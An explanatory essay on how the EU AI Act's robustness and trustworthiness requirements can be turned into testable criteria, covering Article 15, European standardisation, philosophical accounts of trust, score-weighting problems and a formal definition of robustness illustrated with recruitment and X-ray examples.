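# What "trustworthy AI" and "robust AI" mean as technical requirements, and how developers can show compliance

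## How the law states a requirement and leaves the measurement to others

"Trustworthy AI" and "robust AI" began as phrases in ethics guidelines and voluntary codes, and both now appear in law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding technical requirements, including robustness, for AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A robust system is, roughly, one that keeps working properly when its inputs or surroundings differ from what its makers expected. The Act clearly requires developers to build such a system, but it does not specify which test to run or which result is good enough.

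The Act classes recruitment software that scores CVs against a job description and gives a recruiter a shortlist as high-risk. A company selling such a program might ask whether it should check that the ranking stays the same when a CV has a new page layout, a spelling mistake or a clumsy translation. It might also ask whether the program is robust if reformatting the same CVs changes one shortlist in fifty. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) went through the Act's requirements for this kind of system with developers and compliance staff at a bank, and turned the articles into questions for a company to answer. One of these is what numerical threshold "appropriate" robustness corresponds to, which the Act does not specify.

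In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) call this missing work operationalisation, which means turning ethical principles, legal duties and policy aims into specific technical methods, procedures or standards. They list it separately from assessment, which is the ability to evaluate a system at all. The distinction is useful because a laboratory can be very good at measuring a model and still not know which of its measurements the law requires.

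An operational requirement for the recruitment program might be that the shortlist stays the same in at least 98% of cases when testers put each of 5,000 CVs typical of the applicants into three common layouts. (The numbers are invented.) The AI Act doesn't specify the sample, the change to the CVs, the output that must stay the same or the pass mark, so somebody else has to choose them.

### Who has to comply, and for which systems

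Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A firm that builds its recruitment program on another company's language model is still the program's provider and is responsible for the finished system.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, migration control and biometric identification. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A provider may conclude that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that reasoning before selling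 the system.

The intended purpose is the use, context and conditions for which the provider says the system is made. Providers must meet the requirements in light of that purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so their own description of the system determines much of what anyone will test. A company that says its program ranks English-language CVs for office jobs has a narrower task than one that says its program covers all languages and trades.

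There are limits to how far a provider can avoid obligations through its own wording. Under a 2026 amendment, AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation is not a safety component of a product unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### What Article 15 requires

The robustness requirement is in Article 15, together with those for accuracy and cybersecurity. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is five paragraphs long.

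Paragraph 1 imposes a general duty on providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform "consistently" in those respects throughout their lifecycle. A system that does well at launch but decays as its users or data change therefore falls short of the requirement.

Paragraph 2 places a duty on the Commission rather than on providers. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with others such as metrology authorities (the institutes responsible for measurement standards). "Encourage" is a weak verb, and the paragraph sets no deadline. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) interpret the paragraph as an acknowledgement that the methods do not yet exist. That seems right, because legislators who already had a method would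 have had little reason to write the paragraph. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) wrote *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis of the article, partly to inform the future development of these benchmarks and methods.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This duty applies only to accuracy.

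Paragraph 4 contains most of the robustness requirements. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, in particular when people or other systems interact with it. The paragraph mentions redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan, as one way to achieve this. It also covers systems that continue to learn after sale. If the recruitment program retrains on its own past shortlists, it can reinforce an early bias, and the provider must eliminate that risk or reduce it as far as possible.

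Paragraph 5 turns to deliberate attack. Systems must withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's defences must address several threats specific to AI:

- data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data
- model poisoning, where the attacker corrupts a ready-made component that goes into training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make the model err
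- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself

The Act separates two problems that engineers often treat as one. Paragraph 4 of Article 15 covers accidents, under the label "robustness", and paragraph 5 covers attacks, under the label "cybersecurity". A provider who tests only for noise and typing errors has not dealt with the attacks that Article 15 also covers.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article, six about the system's technical properties and behaviour and two about process and documentation. None contains a metric or a threshold. Tamponi and colleagues likewise complain that the provisions set only general objectives.

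The two main phrases set different kinds of requirement. An "appropriate" level has a stopping point, which depends on the purpose and the risk. "As resilient as possible", read literally, has none, since more testing or backup hardware will nearly always add a little resilience. Presumably no regulator will read it that literally, but a provider cannot tell from the wording when to stop.

Leaving the numbers out of such a law is reasonable, provided that somebody else then supplies them. The same five paragraphs have to cover CV ranking, border control and medical devices, and a pass mark that suits one of these would be absurd for another. Any number that legislators fixed in 2024 would also have become outdated.

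### From essential requirement to CE marking

Under EU product law, legislators set the goal and technical bodies specify how to reach it. The AI Act follows this established division of labour.

1. The Act lays down essential requirements: binding goals, without the technical detail. Articles 9 to 15 contain them, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and then accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
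2. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards organisations. It lists the standards the Commission wants and the legal requirements each should serve.
3. A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its members are experts from industry, academia and civil society, who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend but do not draft.
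4. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act. If the text reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. Citation creates a presumption of conformity. If a provider follows the standard, authorities must take the requirements it covers as met unless they can show otherwise.
6. The provider puts the system through a conformity assessment, the check against the legal requirements that has to come before sale or use. Some providers may do this themselves, and others need an independent body.
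7. The provider applies the CE marking, the two letters familiar from toys and phone chargers, and may sell the system across the EU.

The commercial value lies in step 5. The European Commission explains in its published answers on AI standards that the presumption moves the burden of proof onto the public authorities. A provider may ignore the standard and show conformity another way, but it then has to make the whole argument itself, including what "appropriate" means.

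The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers. EN 18286, the first standard to complete the sequence, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. A provider can therefore follow every clause and gain no presumption that its model is robust. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published the necessary decision in the Official Journal. The other standards, including the one on robustness, were still in development in October.

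The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity listed separately. Its general section requires standards to include, where applicable, test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". Standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice, so nobody has to adopt research that is still experimental.

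The entry on accuracy requires standards to make providers choose, declare, measure and validate their metrics. "Accuracy" here means the system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and the percentage of correct answers is only one possible measure of it. The entry on robustness is only two sentences long and requires specifications for robustness that cover everything in Article 15(4).

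That passes the question along almost unchanged. Legislators told the Commission to encourage measurement methods, and the Commission told the committee to cover the paragraph that lacks them. The request also accepts that standards cannot always address each intended purpose, and requires them at least to offer a range of technical options for the manufacturer to assess and apply to its own system. A finished robustness standard could meet that minimum and still leave the recruitment company to choose its own test and, quite possibly, its own pass mark.

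### When the requirement starts to apply

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready in time. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities to supervise the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives both delays as reasons for postponing the dates.

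| High-risk systems | Examples | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, education, biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section B | Machinery, civil aviation | Not directly: the rules for each sector have to take up the equivalent requirements |

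The amendment moved machinery from Section A to the last row. The Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15, but it changed related provisions. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws in Section A already give equal or better protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply in full. The amendment also copies into the Act a rule from the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products. Under certain conditions, a system that meets that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but there is no similar rule for robustness.

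The high-risk rules apply to systems already on sale only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on sale if the first unit of its type and model went on the market before that date. If the recruitment company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027 and then leaves the design alone, it can keep selling the same program to private employers after 2 December without meeting Article 15. Providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

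## What "trustworthy" means, and whether it can be tested

The AI Act has an article on robustness but none on trustworthiness. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, count more than 20 uses of "trustworthy" and related words in the Act. Trustworthy AI is the law's aim, but providers have to meet the separate requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so nobody will test the recruitment program for trustworthiness as such. Auditing firms still sell advice on "trustworthy AI", and standards committees write documents about it, so it matters how much of the idea a test could cover.

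### Three definitions

The EU's use of the term comes from an expert group that advised the European Commission. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) say that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" covers the social environment as well as the technology. The group listed seven requirements, and in July 2020 it published ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist for developers. The guidelines are not binding, and the Act's preamble only encourages providers to adopt extra requirements inspired by them, though *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls them the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness.

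The international standards bodies ISO and IEC needed a definition of trustworthiness that would fit any information technology. Their vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", where "verifiable" includes being measurable and demonstrable through objective evidence. A group within ISO/IEC JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology, wrote this definition by collecting contributions and distilling their common elements. ISO/IEC's overview of trustworthiness in AI uses the same definition. arc42's summary of that overview, *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*, describes it as harmonised with ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary for AI.

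The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI instead of defining it in one sentence. The list is in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations are supposed to balance the characteristics for each use. One of them, "valid and reliable", is necessary for trustworthiness and is the base for the other six. NIST is now revising the framework.

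| Quality | European Commission guidelines | ISO/IEC vocabulary | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its task correctly | Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, reliability, quality, usability | Valid and reliable |
| Copes with changed conditions | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, resilience | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient |
| Safety and security | Technical robustness and safety | Safety, security, integrity, availability, authenticity | Safe; secure and resilient |
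| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| Openness | Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Somebody answers for it | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Controllability | No separate entry |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Not listed | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
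| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Not listed | No separate entry |

The lists overlap on most of the engineering characteristics, and on privacy, transparency and accountability. They differ most on fairness and effects on society. The ISO/IEC vocabulary gives fifteen characteristics as examples and doesn't mention fairness, but different characteristics may apply in different sectors. A recruitment program's list would include fairness because applicants expect it.

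Nearly every entry combines something testers can measure with something people have to decide. In its original checklist, the expert group asked developers whether they could measure if their system was making "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions", a phrase highlighted by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. Testers can count the inaccurate predictions, but somebody has to decide how many are unacceptable. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", which somebody also has to define. Fairness is harder still because, as NIST points out, perceptions of it differ between cultures, and a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

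The ISO/IEC definition looks the most testable of the three because it includes the word "verifiable", but whether a system meets it depends on whose expectations count. An employer may expect a recruitment program to cut 400 CVs to ten in a minute, while an applicant with an unusual career may expect somebody to read the CV properly. Both are stakeholders, and a program can verifiably meet the first expectation while failing the second. NIST acknowledges this and wants human judgement to settle both the metrics and the threshold values.

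### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

Trust is the attitude of someone willing to depend on a person or thing that could let them down. Trustworthiness means deserving that attitude. A reliable thing has done what it should, under given conditions, often enough for people to expect it to do so again.

Being trusted is different from being trustworthy, since swindlers are good at winning trust they don't deserve and honest people sometimes fail to win any. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, borrows the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of someone who is reliable but not trustworthy. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they can rely on him for as long as the sanctions last.

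The difference matters for testing because trust is the easiest of the three to survey. In an online experiment in Japan that Laux and colleagues review, Naomi Aoki asked people about care plans for nursing-care users. More of them trusted an AI-assisted plan over one made without AI when they were told that a human was still involved in the decision. A company could give the same assurance even if that human approved every plan without reading it. Efforts to deserve trust can also fail to produce it. As a step towards openness, the UK required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, but the reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists. So if a survey shows that 90% of recruiters trust a program, the provider should not offer that as evidence that the program deserves their trust.

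### Can a machine be trustworthy at all?

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a category error, because AI can be relied on but not trusted. The argument draws on Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which separates trust from reliance. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Ryan applies this distinction to AI.

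1. Trust is more than reliance. When something we rely on fails, we are disappointed, and when someone we trust fails us, we may feel betrayed.
2. Betrayal is possible only where the trusted party could have acted out of goodwill towards us, or out of a commitment for which others can hold it responsible.
3. An AI system feels no goodwill, and it is not the kind of thing anyone can hold morally responsible.
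4. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.
5. Only something capable of being trusted can be worthy of trust. So no AI system is trustworthy.

Ryan accepts that AI can meet several ordinary conditions of trust. People can be confident that it will do a task, believe it is competent, and be vulnerable to what it does. A self-driving car meets all three conditions, but so does a lift, and people don't feel betrayed when a lift breaks down. Ryan recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", or dropping the phrase, partly because calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the companies responsible for it.

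Ryan wrote about AI built for limited tasks and set general AI aside as speculative. Later general-purpose models don't obviously change the argument, because a model can do many tasks without feeling goodwill or bearing blame.

The second premise is the one to dispute. *Beyond the algorithm* describes an account by Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion on which being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. Goodwill adds to trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. An artefact's obligations come from its functions, whether its designers intended them or it acquired them through a history of successful performance. A CV-ranking program's function is to rank applicants by their fit for the job, so one that ranks them by postcode fails an obligation, even though it has no feelings towards them.

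*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives an answer that is more useful to a test laboratory. It treats trust in AI as trust that a system will fulfil a particular contract, meaning any stated expectation about its behaviour. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. A person's trust is warranted if it results from that capability, and unwarranted if it comes from something else, such as a friendly interface. A claim that a program is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it names the contract. For example, a program might be trusted to produce the same shortlist when an applicant changes the font of their CV, but not to treat foreign degrees correctly.

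Ryan could reply with an objection the paper makes to a "rational account", on which trust is a prediction that somebody will perform. The paper concludes that this is really reliance, and the contract account looks open to the same objection. But a tester has little reason to care about this dispute, because both sides would have the company run the same tests on the same contract. "Reliable" also has a disadvantage as a replacement for "trustworthy". A program that consistently marks down every applicant over fifty is reliable in the everyday sense, while the word "trustworthy" at least prompts people to ask what the program reliably does.

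Ryan's worry about responsibility is the part of the argument worth keeping. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* accommodates it by suggesting that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to the people and processes behind it. The AI Act fits that reading fairly well, since the provider has to meet the requirements and the program can never be legally at fault for a failure. A careful claim of trustworthiness would therefore name the contract, the evidence and the company responsible for both.

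### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues argue that the AI Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal, before the Act became law, and discussed AI in public services. In their reading, the Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. Its proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks and required the risks remaining in high-risk systems to be acceptable. Developers would make most of the judgements about whether risks were acceptable themselves, before sale, and a system with acceptable risks would then count as trustworthy.

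Their main reason is that "acceptable" is a value judgement. An engineer may know better than anyone how often a program will wrongly reject a qualified applicant, but that knowledge gives the engineer no special authority to decide how often is tolerable. They also argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained over time, through controls, communication and accountability, so a label attached before sale comes too early. The label also may not produce trust. In another of Aoki's Japanese studies, people trusted government chatbots less on parental support than on sorting waste, although the proposal classed neither service as high-risk.

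There is little evidence on this last point. Laux and colleagues found 541 papers on trust and AI in the public sector and kept 71, of which only nine were empirical studies that met all their criteria. None of the empirical studies had participants from the EU. This is too weak a basis for promising that the Act will make Europeans trust AI, or for predicting that it won't.

The best reply to the conflation charge is that a law may define its own terms. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) argues that the Act creates a distinct legal notion of trustworthiness, which means managing certain risks under the authority of law. Ho and Caals describe the Act's requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness", which stand in for a quality that nobody can observe directly. Similarly, driving examiners use a short test to judge whether someone will drive carefully for decades, without treating the two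 as the same thing. The enacted text also weakens the complaint about timing, because Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle.

This reply answers the charge of confusion, but two difficulties remain. The first is that the Act is supposed to encourage people to use AI, and people will hear "trustworthy" in its ordinary sense. A legislator who gives the word a narrower legal meaning can't also count on the reassurance that comes with the ordinary one. The second is that Article 9 of the enacted Act still requires a remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges it, so in practice the provider usually makes the first judgement. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that such judgements will not make AI more trustworthy unless the people who make them have legitimacy. A proxy that a company chooses for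 its own product may be good, but applicants who had no say in the choice have little reason to assume it is.

### Why the scores do not add up

Even if everyone agreed on a list of qualities and how to measure each, an employer would still have to choose between two recruitment programs, and a certification body might want to give each program a single grade for trustworthiness. In this invented example, accuracy is the percentage of decisions that match those of a panel of experienced recruiters. Explainability is the percentage of users who, after reading the program's explanation, correctly predict how a change to a CV would affect its ranking. Fairness is the shortlisting rate of the less successful group divided by that of the more successful group, expressed as a percentage, so 100 means equal rates.

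| | Program A | Program B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 | 84 | A |
| Explainability | 60 | 85 | B |
| Fairness | 80 | 70 | A |
| Average with equal weights | 76.7 | 79.7 | B |
| Average with weights of 50%, 10% and 40% | 83.0 | 78.5 | A |
| Equal weights, with accuracy rescaled | 63.3 | 58.3 | A |

If one program had been at least as good on every measure and better on one, the employer could have ranked them without weights. Here each program wins somewhere, so the result depends on how much each measure counts. Writing the weights as *w*, program A comes out ahead whenever

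6*w*(accuracy) + 10*w*(fairness) > 25*w*(explainability)

where the numbers are the gaps between the two programs. If accuracy and fairness count equally, A wins as long as explainability has less than about 24% of the total weight. Nothing in the test results says whether it should have 20% or 30%.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because choosing a scale is another, less visible way of choosing weights. The last row of the table shows this. Suppose a simple keyword filter already reaches 80% accuracy, so the tester reasonably counts only the improvement over that, with 80% becoming 0 and 100% staying at 100. Program A's accuracy score is now 50 and B's is 20, which reverses the ranking even though the programs haven't changed and the weights are still equal.

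NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which suggests comparing the programs by their lowest scores. B ranks higher on the original scale, where its lowest score is 70 and A's is 60, but A ranks higher after the rescaling, where its lowest score is 50 and B's is 20. Anyone applying this rule therefore still has to set an exchange rate between the two characteristics, by deciding what level of explainability is as bad as a given level of accuracy.

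*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, bases its verdict on the risks in each dimension rather than on a total score. Assessors first decide how much protection an application needs in each dimension, then judge the risks that remain. An application cannot be judged trustworthy if it has an unacceptable risk in any dimension that needs medium or high protection. If the risks are negligible in all those dimensions, it passes. In intermediate cases, the developer must show that conflicting aims made the remaining risks hard to avoid and explain which aims it prioritized. The assessor must then explain the verdict in detail.

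This is a better procedure than an average, because good accuracy can't make up for serious discrimination. It also fits the view in the EU guidelines that some rights, such as human dignity, are not open to balancing. But it only sorts systems into pass or fail, so it can't rank two systems that both pass. It also still requires value judgements to decide what counts as "unacceptable" or "negligible".

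If a standard set the weights, at 50%, 10% and 40% for example, every laboratory would get the same answer from the same scores. But the standards committee would have decided how much explanation an applicant should give up for a more accurate ranking, and employers and applicants might reasonably disagree with it. A standard can avoid taking sides by requiring providers to report each score separately, state the weights or minimum levels they used, and show whether a modest change in these would reverse the result.

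### What can become a test item

Recent attempts to write trustworthy-AI requirements mostly leave out numerical thresholds. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) combines two existing methods for recording what a software system must do, one of which covers 60 concerns that arise in machine-learning projects. Its example is a hiring platform. The sample entry for robustness concerns the system's performance "under input perturbations", meaning changes to the input, but it doesn't specify which changes, which measure of performance or how much loss to allow. The entry for explainability requires a plain-language explanation with every decision. A tester could check that requirement as written, but a useless explanation would pass. The gaps are understandable in a short vision paper whose entries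 are only illustrations, but a company that copied the template would still have to do most of the work of making its requirements testable.

Others report much the same. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) write in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* that practical frameworks for trustworthy AI are "not yet a reality". *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), a literature review, finds that consensus and practical strategies are still lacking. The 2026 questions from Punzi and colleagues do not set a robustness threshold either.

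Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues sensibly suggest defining the operating domain before designing the system. The operating domain is the stated range of inputs and conditions in which the system is meant to work, including its users, data sources and tasks. For the recruitment program, it might be CVs in English, in PDF or Word format, for office jobs in Ireland. Without such a statement, there is nothing to test the system against, because any failure could be outside what the company promised.

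Once the domain is fixed, a laboratory can test several parts of "trustworthy". It can measure the program's accuracy, reliability and response to specified changes in the input, try a specified set of attacks, and check whether the program reveals personal data from its training set. Each test still needs a pass mark, but people who disagree about the pass mark can agree on the measured result.

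Fairness, explainability and human oversight can be tested only after somebody has chosen what to measure. For fairness, the company must choose which groups to compare and whether to compare their shortlisting rates or how often the program rejects qualified people in each group. For explainability, it must choose who the explanation is for and what it should help them do, such as helping a recruiter spot a mistaken rejection. To test oversight, the company can plant 50 bad rankings among 1,000 and count how many the recruiters overrule. This would reveal recruiters who approve everything unread, which a written policy on oversight would not.

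Other parts can never be tested, such as whose expectations matter, which remaining risks are acceptable, how to trade one quality against another, and whether an employer should use such a program at all. A company can only decide these, or follow someone else's decision, and write down the reasons. An auditor can then check that the record exists, names the person who decided, and predates the test results. The date matters because a company that already knows its program scores 60 for explainability will find it easy to believe that 60 is enough.

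## What "robust" means: of what, to what, where and within what tolerance

Laboratories can test robustness once someone has defined it for a specific system, but the main international definition is too broad to test. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report that CEN and CENELEC later adopted for Europe, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note, these circumstances include hardware failures as well as unusual inputs.

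No system can work under all conditions. A program that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays will fail if the image is completely black, if it shows a knee, or if the computer loses power. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical study of robustness, cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every model has some conditions of use in which its performance drops. Roughly, a model relies on patterns in its training data, and there could always be a population in which those patterns are reversed.

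Under the procedure that ISO/IEC recommends, too, somebody has to specify which circumstances "any" covers. The first step is to state the robustness goals, including what to test and which metrics will decide the result.

### The four parts of a robustness claim

Freiesleben and Grote call the thing that should stay stable the "target" and the thing that changes the "modifier". A claim of robustness must also say which changes to the modifier count and how much the target may move. Tamponi and colleagues put the first two parts more simply, as robustness "of what" and "to what", and measure any loss from a baseline under normal conditions. Together these give a definition that a tester can use: a system is robust if a chosen measure of its performance stays within a stated tolerance, under named perturbations, in a stated operating domain. As a formula:

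*Q*(*S*, *D*) − *Q*(*S*, *p*(*D*)) ≤ *τ*, for every *p* in *P*

- *S* is the system under test.
- *D* is the operating domain, which a sample of test cases represents in practice.
- *Q* is the performance measure, where higher is better, such as the percentage of tuberculosis cases the program finds.
- *P* is the list of perturbations, *p* is any one of them, and *p*(*D*) is the operating domain after that change.
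- *τ* (the Greek letter tau) is the tolerance, in the same units as *Q*.

If a program finds 90% of cases under normal conditions (the baseline) and 88% after a perturbation, the loss is two percentage points. The program passes if the tolerance is three points and fails if it is one.

Each symbol stands for a choice, and the choice of *Q* can reverse the result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have tuberculosis. With the old scanner, the program finds 45 of them and correctly clears 855 of the other 950. With a new scanner, it finds only 30 but correctly clears 870. It is right about 900 patients with either scanner, so its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but it now finds 60% of tuberculosis cases instead of 90%. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented.)

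Nolte and colleagues point out that a model can look more robust under one metric than another, and suggest research into "robustness hacking", the deliberate choice of a favourable metric. The Act's documentation rules offer some protection because they cover accuracy for specific groups of people as well as overall. A provider could sensibly report the loss under each perturbation both by group and overall.

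Sometimes individual outputs need to stay the same, rather than average performance. If a new scanner turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, the program's accuracy is unchanged but 40 patients get a different result. The earlier requirement that 98% of shortlists stay the same applies to individual outputs. Freiesleben and Grote's own formula covers both kinds of requirement because it limits the size of a change in either direction. The version above counts only losses because few hospitals would object to a program that found more cases.

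Tamponi and colleagues choose *P* by looking at the use case, the data and the model. Images can be blurred or badly lit, while text can have typing errors, substituted words or a different style. Protection against attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

Because the claim must hold for every *p*, a single failure disproves it, however unlikely that perturbation is. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights each possibility by its likelihood and can therefore give a reassuring estimate even if the worst case would be disastrous. A provider can still leave a rare perturbation off the list, but it should then say so and explain why.

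### One X-ray classifier, three results

Suppose the tuberculosis program's operating domain is chest X-rays of adults at three hospitals. It normally finds 90% of cases, and the tolerance is three percentage points.

| Specification | Perturbation | Cases found | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Images come from a different model of X-ray machine | 84% | 6 points | Fail |
| Random noise | Each pixel changes at random by up to 2 of 256 grey levels | 89% | 1 point | Pass |
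| Deliberate manipulation | An attacker chooses the change to each pixel, also up to 2 grey levels | 15% | 75 points | Fail |

The noise and the attack have the same size limit, and a radiologist might not notice either. But the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose every change to push the result in the same direction. In the formula, *P* for the noise test contains a single operation, adding random noise. For the attack, *P* contains every permitted combination of pixel changes, and the program has to cope with the worst of them.

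A new scanner may change contrast, resolution and image format all at once, even though it isn't designed to fool the program. A hospital about to replace its scanners would learn little from the noise test, although the provider could truthfully advertise the program as "robust to noise".

Tests of real medical classifiers differ in the same way. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of image classifiers that use the same broad type of neural network. In one, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other images from that hospital and on a US collection. In the other, researchers attacked a kidney-cancer classifier in six ways, each at three strengths. Both teams measured how well the classifier separated patients with and without the disease, before and after the change, but neither result could substitute for the other.

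The tuberculosis study also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the US images had features associated with it. A drop in performance could therefore come from the new population or from the different definition of a positive case.

### Accuracy, reliability and other neighbouring terms

Accuracy is how well a system does its task, and robustness is how much of that performance remains after a change. A program that reports "no tuberculosis" for every patient is perfectly robust, because its answer stays the same whatever the scanner, noise or attack. A robustness requirement therefore needs a minimum baseline performance as well as a tolerance.

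The European standards committee has begun to treat accuracy and robustness separately. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's national standards body, DIN, lists a European standard covering both, which the committee began in May 2025. DIN now also lists separate parts on accuracy and robustness, both begun on 4 August 2026.

Most tests still use accuracy to measure robustness. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that this practice lacks a theoretical justification and proposes a different metric. For a product test, though, the practice is easy to defend, because missed cases harm patients. It misleads mainly when the provider reports the drop in accuracy without the baseline.

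When people speak of confidence in a model's outputs, they usually mean reliability, as Vandenburgh (2023) observes in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. But a model can be reliable under given conditions for a bad reason. Freiesleben and Grote mention a pneumonia model that relied on irrelevant details such as hooks at the edges of the X-rays. It could be right nine times out of ten at a hospital where the hooks happened to correlate with the disease, and fail at another hospital. The use of "reliability" varies, however, and *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, discusses this kind of failure in real use as a problem of reliability.

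Generalisation usually means performing well on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Robustness concerns performance when the distribution changes. Freiesleben and Grote consider generalisation insufficient for robustness but necessary, since there is little point in asking whether a program works with a new scanner if it can't process new images from the old one.

*Robustness and Generalization* (2010) uses "robust" in a different sense, so its theorem that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust" only seems to contradict the previous point. The theorem is about the method that produces a model, and it compares average errors on training examples with average errors on test examples, so a provider can't use it to show that a finished product will still work after a change of scanner.

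In ordinary engineering usage, resilience includes recovering from failure. If the X-ray program crashes on a damaged file, restarts within ten seconds and sends the file to a radiologist, it is resilient even though it did not keep working. ISO/IEC lists robustness and resiliency as separate properties, but Article 15(4) describes robustness as being "as resilient as possible", so the legal term is broad enough to include recovery. The formula captures recovery only if *Q* measures the whole service, for example by counting the patients who get a correct result within an hour.

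Cybersecurity overlaps with adversarial robustness but covers more. For example, someone who steals patients' data or copies the model has breached security without changing the model's outputs.

### Robust at one input, or everywhere

So far *Q* has been an average over many cases, but researchers also study robustness at a single input. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025) defines a program as locally robust at one X-ray if it gives the same answer for every image within a set distance *ε* (epsilon) of that X-ray. The program is globally robust in its "tuberculosis" answers if it is locally robust at every realistic image to which it gives that answer.

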